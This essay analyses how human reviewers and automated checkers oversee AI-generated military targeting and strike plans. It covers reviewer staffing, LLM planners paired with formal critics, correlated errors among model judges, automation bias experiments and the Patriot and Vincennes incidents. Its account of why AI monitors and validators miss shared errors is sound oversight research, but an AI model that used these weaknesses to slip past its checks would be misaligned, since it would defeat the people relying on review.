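Dwoskin's sources said that vetting a recommendation in Gaza took between three minutes and five hours. To show how much the time per target matters, the table applies that range to GZERO Media's figures for Maven, which are 1,000 targets a day before it gained language models and 5,000 after.

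| Time per target | Reviewers on duty, 1,000 a day | Reviewers on duty, 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 104 |
| 5 hours | 208 | 1,042 |

These figures are also based on nominations arriving at a steady rate. Twenty-one reviewers can complete 42 checks an hour, so if 100 nominations arrive within an hour, the last of them waits more than two hours. A missile launcher may have left by then. Someone has to decide whether to let targets go, keep more reviewers on duty than an average day requires, or spend less time on each check. Shorter checks are the easiest option to adopt without a deliberate decision, because they need no new staff and lose no targets that anyone would notice.

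Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern has some support, because requiring a person to approve every target does not determine whether that person has three minutes or thirty for the check.

A force can save time by reviewing only the nominations to which the software assigns low confidence, but it would then approve the software's most confident mistakes unread. Image classifiers can assign high confidence to a wrong identification, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these confidence estimates "often dubious". Reviewing a random sample of the high-confidence nominations as well would at least show how often such mistakes occur.

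### What a program can check

A program can make some of these checks for reviewers in a fraction of a second, but others need information that no program has.

| Question | What the answer requires | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the aircraft have enough fuel, and is the target within range? | A calculation from performance data | A program |
| Do two tasks need the same aircraft at the same time? | The schedule | A program |
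| Is the target on the no-strike list? | Coordinates and the list | A program |
| Is the pilot qualified to use this weapon? | The squadron's current records | A program, if it has the records |
| Who is in the building now? | A fresh observation | A person with a live source |
| Would destroying the target serve the commander's aim? | Judgment | A person |

A program can compare a thousand targets with a no-strike list almost instantly and without skipping a line, but it cannot flag a protected site that is missing from the list.

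Pilot qualifications can be quick or slow to check, depending on where the records are kept. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a target that requires four long-range AGM-158B missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s that can carry two missiles each. The plan looks complete, but pilots need a specific qualification to use this missile, and unless their records are in the database, someone has to ask the squadron. Individual units keep much of this information only in their own slides and spreadsheets. Once they share it, the check takes almost no time, so collecting records may save reviewers more time than a better planning model would.

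Suppose a program can answer the questions that take up 20 of the 30 minutes reviewers spend on each target. Automating those questions would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 21 to seven. If the force kept all 21, each could spend the full 30 minutes on who is in the building and whether the strike makes sense.

### Pairing a language model with a checker

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed an automated planning loop in which a language model drafts a plan and separate programs, called critics, check it. "Hard" critics check correctness, including timing and resources. "Soft" critics, which may be language models, assess matters such as style and the user's preferences. If a hard critic finds a fault, a controller combines the critics' objections into a new instruction and the model tries again.

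VAL, a standard program for validating plans, is a typical hard critic. It uses a formal description of what each action requires and changes. It goes through the plan action by action, checking that each action's requirements are met at that point and that the plan reaches its goal. Such a critic is sound if it never passes a plan that breaks a rule in its description. The loop has the same guarantee, but only for the rules in the description, so in the model above c is 100 per cent for faults that break one of those rules and zero for all others.

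People help to write the rules once for each kind of problem and clarify each new problem, but they do not review the draft plans. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that reviewing them would take more time than people have. They also warn of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. A person who keeps correcting a model may similarly end up supplying the plan, as the human feedback to COA-GPT partly did.

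Researchers argued for outside critics because models checked their own answers badly. In graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points must have different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it gave its first one. It failed to recognise correct colourings and went on to give wrong ones. With VAL as the outside critic, language models solved 82 per cent of problems in Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, within 15 rounds. They solved only about 10 per cent when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, because the models then seldom produced a plausible plan for VAL to approve.

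Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the loop on four sets of scheduling problems, with up to ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8 to 24 per cent on travel itineraries, from 3 to 40 per cent on trips between cities, and from 56 to 83 per cent on calendar appointments. The system released only plans that its critics had passed.

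That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the critics were the benchmark's own marking code. A plan that passed them was correct by definition, and nobody has equivalent code for a strike plan. On about three-quarters of the itineraries, GPT-4o also had no approved plan after ten attempts. Having no plan is safer for a staff than having a bad one that looks good, but the staff then has to write the plan itself.

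A loop of this kind also changes which errors reach people. Suppose that of every 100 drafts, 30 are viable, 60 contain a fault that the critics can detect, and 10 contain only a fault that they cannot. The model redrafts until a plan passes. If the new drafts have the same mix, the unsound share falls from 70 per cent of drafts to 25 per cent of released plans. This is a large improvement, but the critics could not detect any of the remaining errors, and a human reviewer who works through the same list of rules will not find them either.

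Language models have become much better at planning since 2024. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 new problems, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks to stack. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program and none for the much older GPT-3.5. Language models can therefore plan, at least for puzzles with complete and explicit rules. Unlike conventional planners, however, they don't guarantee that the plans they return are valid, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL and discarded those that failed.

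Newer models are also better at checking plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 judged whether plans in a simple benchmark were valid. It was right 99.6 per cent of the time when it judged them directly. When it first translated each plan into a formal model for a conventional program to check, accuracy was 95.9 per cent and the process took about three times as long. Another 6.9 per cent of the plans got no verdict because of translation errors. About 0.6 per cent of the plans approved by the formal method were invalid.

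The method with formal guarantees did slightly worse than the method without them, probably because of translation errors. Some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do, and a proof about a mistranslated plan does not show that the original plan works. GPT-5's 99.6 per cent comes from short puzzles with all the rules in the text, so it would be unwise to expect a similar figure for an air campaign.

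In the experiments reported in *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), exact feedback from a critic occasionally fixed a plan that was nearly right, but not reliably. In *SokoBench* (2026), the model instead wrote a formal statement of the problem and a conventional planner solved it, which was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone. A staff with only minutes would have to count that delay against its break-even time.

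In war, a validator also has to simulate an enemy. Huang and colleagues ran plans by the language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking through three versions of their simulator. In the easier scenario, the plans succeeded 67 per cent of the time when another language model, GLM-5, was the validator, but only 7 and 4 per cent of the time under the two alternatives. Every figure reported for GLM-5 as a validator is a multiple of one-third, so the 67 per cent may be two successes in three runs. That result would still be very unlikely if the true rate were around 5 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain, but a lenient validator evidently can approve plans that would nearly always fail under a stricter one.

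### Why two checks may be worth little more than one

In the earlier example, 70 per cent of the tool's plans are viable and a checker catches half of the unsound ones, which leaves 18 per cent of approved plans unsound. Adding a second checker that also catches half, and whose misses are independent of the first's, raises the combined catch rate to 75 per cent and cuts the unsound share to 10 per cent. If the second checker misses exactly the plans that the first one missed, the share stays at 18 per cent even though the staff has doubled its checking.

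Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. When two models make different mistakes, their disagreement can prompt staff to look again, but a shared mistake gives no such warning.

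More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. Buying the checker from a different company may not help much. In Kim and colleagues' data, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

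Using a different kind of program as the checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different type of automated judge made correlated errors. Possible causes include similar training and an overly literal reading of the criteria, but the data could not separate them. None of these studies tested military plans, so their percentages don't carry over, but there is no obvious reason why target nominations would avoid the same problem.

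Kim and colleagues also found that a model overrates weaker models when grading them, because it marks wrong answers it shares with them as correct. If a force uses a language model somewhat better than the planner to judge the planner's viability, it will probably overestimate p and may then decide that it needs fewer reviewers.

Shared data is a more basic problem than shared training. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but it became a school two years ago. A language model includes the building in a strike plan, a second model confirms that the plan agrees with the database, and a conventional program finds no match on the no-strike list. The three programs work in different ways and each works correctly, but none detects the error because none has data showing that the building is now a school.

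A check is independent of a plan to the extent that it uses different evidence. A new picture of the site, a call to someone who knows the town, or an old map from a different source could reveal a mistake in the plan. An analyst's approval adds less assurance than it appears to if the analyst read the same file as the software. In Iraq in 2016, headquarters required someone to watch the house just before the strike. That check was independent, but it took an aircraft, a video link and several people's attention, so a force can't easily do it a thousand times a day.

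Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that software that brings many sources together should make cross-checking easier, but they fear that staffs will do less of it, believing the system "already cross-checks everything".

### How far testing can replace checking

A force might reasonably check less of a tool's output if the tool has proved reliable in tests, but establishing that reliability takes many tests. The force would have to check about 300 plans in a row without finding a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent are unsound. It would need about 3,000 to show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a thousand are unsound. The test plans also have to be independent of one another.

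Such a result holds for the version and conditions tested. A program that calculates fuel correctly in a thousand varied cases will very likely keep doing so, and nobody needs to redo its sums by hand. Test results for image recognition may not carry over to new conditions. Maven's detection scores fell sharply in its first weeks in Ukraine. Test results for a language model no longer apply when another model replaces it, as happened in Maven in 2026.

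Advance testing can replace much of the checking of calculations and some of the checking of detections. It can replace almost none of the checking of current facts, because no advance test can establish who will be in a particular house on a particular night. This split roughly matches what programs and people each do well.

The Pentagon's testing can't yet support even the first two. In *Artificial Intelligence and War* (June 2025), Kuntz urged the department to develop tools to measure and reduce algorithms' errors. Kuntz saw no sign of department-wide metrics that could inform decisions in the field, in a command centre or in a wargame, though some individual programmes had excellent measures of their own. Official guidance was general, calling for AI that is "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, and governable", and a commander can't derive an acceptable error rate from that.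 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that AI presents unique challenges for a department with a long record of fielding advanced technology.

Kuntz proposed that selected combatant commands and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) compete for a few years to build the necessary tools, and that the secretary then choose the best. Her assessment is more than a year old and relies on public information, so the department may have made progress since. NGA's accreditation of image-analysis models is progress on one part of the process.

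In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the military still generally lacked tools to detect AI failures automatically or to warn operators when an output was more likely to be wrong. They regard continuous testing, retraining and certified operators as essential, and want the CDAO to fund evaluation teams at the combatant commands. They also recommend using new planning tools in command centres during real operations to learn from the experience. This is a sensible way to find faults that exercises would not reveal, as long as the existing process runs alongside and the staff does not yet depend on the new tool. Without those conditions, the faults could harm people in real strikes before anyone finds them.

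Continuous testing can take fairly little work. Suppose a force nominates 1,000 targets a day and independently investigates a random 50 of them at 30 minutes each. This takes 25 hours of work a day, compared with 500 to investigate every nomination. If 10 per cent of the nominations are wrong, and the investigators find every error in their sample, they will find about five a day and will soon notice if the rate doubles. But about 95 of each day's wrong nominations will still be on the list.

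## How a single reviewer responds to an AI recommendation

A force can learn from sampling how often its software is wrong, but a reviewer still has to accept or reject each nomination. Kahn and colleagues sort the results of this decision into four types.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

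The table leaves out missed alerts, the other form of automation bias, because they give the reviewer no advice to follow or reject. Its labels also describe results rather than causes, so a reviewer who carefully checks a wrong nomination against an outdated file and approves it is in the same cell as one who approves it without reading it.

The example of 1,000 nominations, 900 right and 100 wrong, shows why a remedy for one error can worsen the other. The first row of the next table repeats the original reviewers' results, and the other two are invented.

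| Reviewers | Right, followed | Right, rejected | Wrong, followed | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 | 45 | 40 | 60 |
| Told to be more sceptical | 720 | 180 | 20 | 80 |
| Given better evidence | 880 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Telling reviewers to be sceptical halves the number of wrong nominations they approve, but they also reject 135 more correct ones, because they apply a stricter standard without any new way to tell which nominations are correct. If a commander urges them to trust the software, they approve more wrong nominations and reject fewer correct ones. Better evidence, such as a recent picture of the site, can reduce both errors.

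Which error matters more depends on the task. Rejecting a correct target nomination in a deliberate campaign may only cause a delay, whereas rejecting a correct missile warning may lead to the deaths of people in the missile's path.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. The director of a compulsory course had emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

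Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After each answer, most participants saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. In the five harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the recommendation by looking at the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds when they counted errors.

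| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right AI advice, as coded | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last percentages for each group differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is the cadets' 20 errors divided by all 516 trials, including those where the advice was right and this error was impossible. If about half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 8 per cent of some 258 opportunities, and the public did so in about 18 per cent of some 796. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model of the 870 usable trials with wrong advice, and they also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are the better guide to how often someone follows wrong advice.

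The 45 per cent is much harder to interpret because it probably includes trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the two conflicted, but their totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which comes to 519 trials, and the table reports 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,580, and the reported figure is 1,592. If the trials with agreement were included, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

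This would also explain why the cadets' rejection count is so high. If about 258 of their trials had correct advice, 229 rejections would be 89 per cent of them, which is hard to believe unless most of those cadets already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that some people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust. The figure is therefore weak support for their conclusions that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias and that it was equally common in both groups.

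The evidence for a difference in automation bias is stronger. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, so the cadets probably had more chances to be misled by wrong advice that contradicted a correct first answer. They still followed wrong advice less often.

The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical model neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. General military training could be the reason, or the cadets may have taken an aircraft identification test more seriously. The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT became widely known in between.

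The cadets also changed their answers more often when they were told the source was well tested. They did so in 8.5 per cent of trials when it was described as having had "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The young members of the public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well calibrated, and in most settings it would be. In this experiment, however, the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reviewer who responds strongly to claims about testing relies on whoever makes them to be accurate.

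The results may not apply well to a targeting cell, because cadets lack officers' experience, the task was a simple visual comparison, and mistakes had no consequences. The experiment also could not test missed alerts, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. The experiment is good evidence that automation bias varies between groups of people, but the 8 per cent figure should not be used as an estimate for officers reviewing strikes.

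### Familiarity with AI and the difficulty of checking

The 702 members of the public came from a larger experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

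The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it does not measure how often people were wrong to switch. The fall to 16 per cent also depends on the relatively few people near the top of the scale. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Another of their results is more useful for choosing reviewers. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew little about AI were right in about half of the changes they made after AI advice, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped these people recognise which advice to take. But Horowitz and Kahn only measured what people already knew about AI, so a course on it might not have the same effect.

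People who were better at the task also relied less on the software. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by only about 2 percentage points.

Participants in all these trials could, in principle, check the advice easily by comparing three features with a guide. Most target nominations take far more work to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies of people working with automation that caused errors, and rated how difficult the output was to check. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically when they had to diagnose a problem and the machine's answer was hard to check. Researchers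 in aviation and process control had generally believed that it occurred only when people had several tasks at once.

Target identification resembles diagnosis in that a reviewer has to combine several uncertain pieces of evidence into one judgment. Automation bias is therefore probably more common with a thick intelligence file than with a drawing of an aircraft. How much more common is uncertain, because the studies reported automation bias in very different ways and few compared it statistically with a group that had no automation.

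Medical prescribing provides evidence on what happens when software fails to give an alert, which the aircraft experiments could not. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants failed to notice prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and they also acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Interruptions and more complex prescriptions made no difference, although the researchers had expected them to. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would also have caused errors. In targeting, a reviewer might similarly assume that a building is unprotected because the software did not flag it.

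### Why a reliable system's errors are harder to catch

Reliable software gives a reviewer good reason to check less. Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, report that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch the errors of a generally reliable system when they have several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift, conditions that will be familiar in an operations centre. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute the effect of several tasks to competition for attention, with people shifting attention from the automated task to the manual ones.

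Suppose a reviewer sees 50 nominations a day. If 10 per cent are wrong, checking uncovers up to five errors a day, and the reviewer soon learns what they look like. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, an error turns up about once every 20 days. Between errors, the checks only cause delay, and a tired reviewer will reasonably begin to shorten them.

Better software can let more errors through if reviewers become less attentive. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 nominations and reviewers catch 80 per cent, 20 remain. If an upgrade halves the errors to 50 but reviewers relax and catch only half, 25 remain. A larger improvement would outweigh the loss of attention. With ten errors and a catch rate of 20 per cent, eight would remain, which is 60 per cent fewer than the original 20, although the software would be making 90 per cent fewer errors.

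### The Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had good reason to trust it in Iraq in 2003. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary by a Pentagon advisory committee, reports that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Patriot batteries also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

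One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent a coded signal to the aircraft's identification transponder, received no reply and fired.

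The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had a fault. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

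The low base rate of enemy missiles also made their task harder. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles that the Patriots engaged. A system that misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 would have produced about four false alarms. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

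Officers had become less able to use their control over the Patriot system. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) attributed part of the problem to 12 years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles, during which officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

The crew followed wrong advice, which is automation bias by the definition in the table. But they also followed their rules, and US Central Command's investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Kahn and colleagues distinguish an individual's bias from procedures that call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. The Tornado case is closer to the second, and choosing more sceptical operators would not have changed the procedures.

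The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 by the cruiser USS Vincennes is the usual example of the opposite error. On 3 July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, its crew mistook the approaching airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, whose report was published as the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

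Officers in the control room believed the aircraft was descending towards them at a fighter's speed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at 400 to 475 miles an hour, inside its normal air corridor. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded this accurately, and at least one other American ship nearby interpreted the same information correctly.

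*Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, a Los Angeles Times report on Fogarty's findings, describes a crew under stress who misinterpreted data on an aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. Kahn and colleagues oversimplify the case when they write that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output, because misinterpreting data is different from considering a recommendation and turning it down.

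The computer also contributed to the confusion. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked for an update on track 4474, the number he had for the approaching aircraft, and was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of track 4474, but the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet and was now tracking the airliner as 4131. The crew had correct data about the airliner on board but acted against it, partly because this answer described the jet.

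A general instruction to trust the computer might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, although it would not have resolved the confusion over track numbers. At the Patriot battery, trust in the computer contributed to the error. Both crews needed a quick way to check whether the particular aircraft they were tracking was a threat.

### When a person and a machine do better together

On average, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, so human review of AI output cannot be assumed to improve it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23.

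The average combines gains and losses. In experiments where people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

One set of experiments in their data used AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each of two tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

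If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 95 per cent of the time for birds and 88 per cent for reviews. The bird-watchers came close to that limit because they were good at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI, which seems likely.

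A short calculation shows how good the reviewer has to be. As in the earlier model of checking, p is the share of recommendations that are right and c is the catch rate. Write f for the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

share of correct decisions = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Accepting every recommendation would give p correct decisions, so the reviewer improves on the software only if

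(1 − p)c > pf

When the software is right 73 per cent of the time, the share of unsound plans the reviewer catches (c) has to be more than 2.7 times the share of sound plans the reviewer mistakenly rejects (f) for review to do better than break even. When the software is right 97 per cent of the time, like the best tool in DASH-3, c has to be more than 32 times f. A reviewer who mistakenly rejects 2 per cent of the sound plans would then have to catch about 65 per cent of the unsound ones to break even.

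Overall accuracy treats approving an unsound plan and rejecting a sound one as equally bad, which is rarely true of strikes. If approving an unsound plan is ten times as harmful, the reviewer has to catch only 6.5 per cent of the unsound plans to be worthwhile. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can therefore still reduce the harm, and an air force that reports only accuracy might wrongly conclude that its reviewers are useless.

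The results also depended on the kind of task. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose among fixed options. They did slightly better when it was to create something, such as text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. Approving target nominations resembles choosing among options, and drafting courses of action resembles creating something, so a language model may be more useful for helping people draft plans than for recommending whether to approve a target.

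Another promising arrangement is to divide the work in advance and give the AI only the parts it does better. Three of the experiments tried this and found a small average gain, but the estimate was far too uncertain to rely on. In targeting, a program would do the calculations and a person would handle current observation. Averages from this research are a poor guide to any single system because results varied greatly between experiments. Many participants were students or online workers who had no responsibility for the outcome.

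Later studies in medicine show that language models can mislead professionals too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which a language model's diagnostic advice swayed physicians even when it was wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when it had led them to change a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. A reviewer's feeling of having checked a plan thoroughly is therefore poor evidence that they did.

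### Which remedies work

Reviewers who judge a case before they see the advice cannot simply adopt it. An analyst who has already written "school" will notice if the software's label is "barracks". Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order helped. Judging first also makes reviewers do all the work that the software was supposed to save. A force could require it for only a random tenth of its nominations, which would also give the force a record of c and f.

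Evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers the AI's confidence helps. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review that concentrated on health care, listed updated confidence levels among the features that could reduce over-reliance. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference across Vaccaro and colleagues' much larger set of experiments. This may be because a confidence score directs a reviewer's attention to the right cases only if the score is accurate.

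The AI's explanations made no significant difference in those experiments either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Features that prompt people to verify the output independently worked better. This makes sense, because a reviewer can find an error by following a link to the original photograph, whereas a fluent explanation of a wrong nomination is another reason to accept it.

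*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) proposes relying less on explanations and more on training soldiers' practical judgment. Wood and Rebera point out that a system can correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss a reason not to attack. That is a good argument for keeping a person involved, but they offer no experiment showing that such training helps people catch a machine's mistakes. Intuition developed without the software may also be a poor guide to how the software fails.

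Warning people about errors changes how they check, but doesn't always make them check more. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl, Fleiß and colleagues, 2023) tested this in personnel selection. People warned of system errors clicked about 22 times in one layer of detailed information, compared with 12 in the control group, but spent 121 seconds on another layer, compared with 234. The groups had about 30 people each and varied a great deal. These figures measure effort and do not show whether anyone caught more mistakes.

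Planting known errors in a reviewer's queue would measure the catch rate directly. Adding five planted errors a day to a reviewer's usual 50 nominations would produce 100 tests in 20 working days. If the reviewer caught 70 of them, the true catch rate would be between about 60 and 79 per cent. The planted errors would also make wrong nominations more common, which should reduce the inattention that reliable software encourages. But reviewers who expect planted errors may also reject more right nominations, so the force has to measure that rate (f) too. The planted errors must be as subtle as real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high. Someone must also make sure that no planted nomination the reviewer approves reaches a pilot.

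Making checks easier is better supported than most of these remedies, since Lyell and Coiera found automation bias where checking was difficult. They suggest reducing the mental load. For a target nomination, this could mean showing the newest image, its date and the original source on the same screen. The benefit is a reasonable inference rather than a measured result. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reviewed the interventions tried up to then, including ones aimed at verification, and found little success.

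Armed forces most often propose training as the remedy, and the cadets' low rate of automation bias is encouraging. But Patriot crews were fully trained too, and their training taught them to trust the system. The important part of training is practice on cases in which the software is wrong. An academy could test this by randomly assigning some officers to such practice, then giving every officer the same mixture of right and wrong nominations and counting how often they approve wrong ones and reject right ones.

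## How AI changes deliberation in a staff

A reviewer who receives a finished nomination can accept or reject it. A planning staff has more influence because its members argue about a plan while writing it. Most of their deliberation, the weighing of reasons, alternatives and objections before a decision, takes place in those arguments. When software writes the first draft, the staff may skip the arguments or have more time for them.

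### What planning does besides produce a plan

Suppose a staff planning a strike on a bridge can choose between two routes. The northern route is shorter, but two days ago there was an air defence battery beside it. The intelligence officer thinks the battery is still there and the operations officer doubts it. The staff chooses the southern route, records the battery's position as an assumption and asks for a new picture. The refuelling planner objects that the longer route needs a second tanker, and they find one. In the morning the new picture shows the battery has gone. The staff can switch routes within minutes, because its members know why they rejected the northern one and what else in the plan depended on that choice.

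A program might have written the same plan in under a minute. But unless the draft included the reasons for its route, the staff would not have known that the missing battery had reopened the northern route or that the second tanker was free for another mission. By discussing the plan, they learned about the problem and identified an assumption that someone could check. The refuelling officer also had a chance to object while the plan was still easy to change.

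*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that when AI generates plans, the model's reliability in isolation matters less than whether people and software together can understand a changing situation and adapt to it.

Manual planning is slow, which forces a staff to do some of this learning. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, notes that the labour of drafting used to make planners dwell on complex issues. But staffs don't learn from all slow work. The targeting officer in Iraq would have learned just as much about the depot if software had pasted his stills into PowerPoint. The effect of AI on a staff's understanding therefore depends on which work it removes.

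### Campaign planning at US Forces Japan

Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where he and his colleagues used language models in their routine planning. They mostly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven on classified networks, and they experimented with Ask Sage, which offers models from several companies. They were designing a campaign, which sets a command's priorities over a long period, so his account is only indirect evidence about strike planning.

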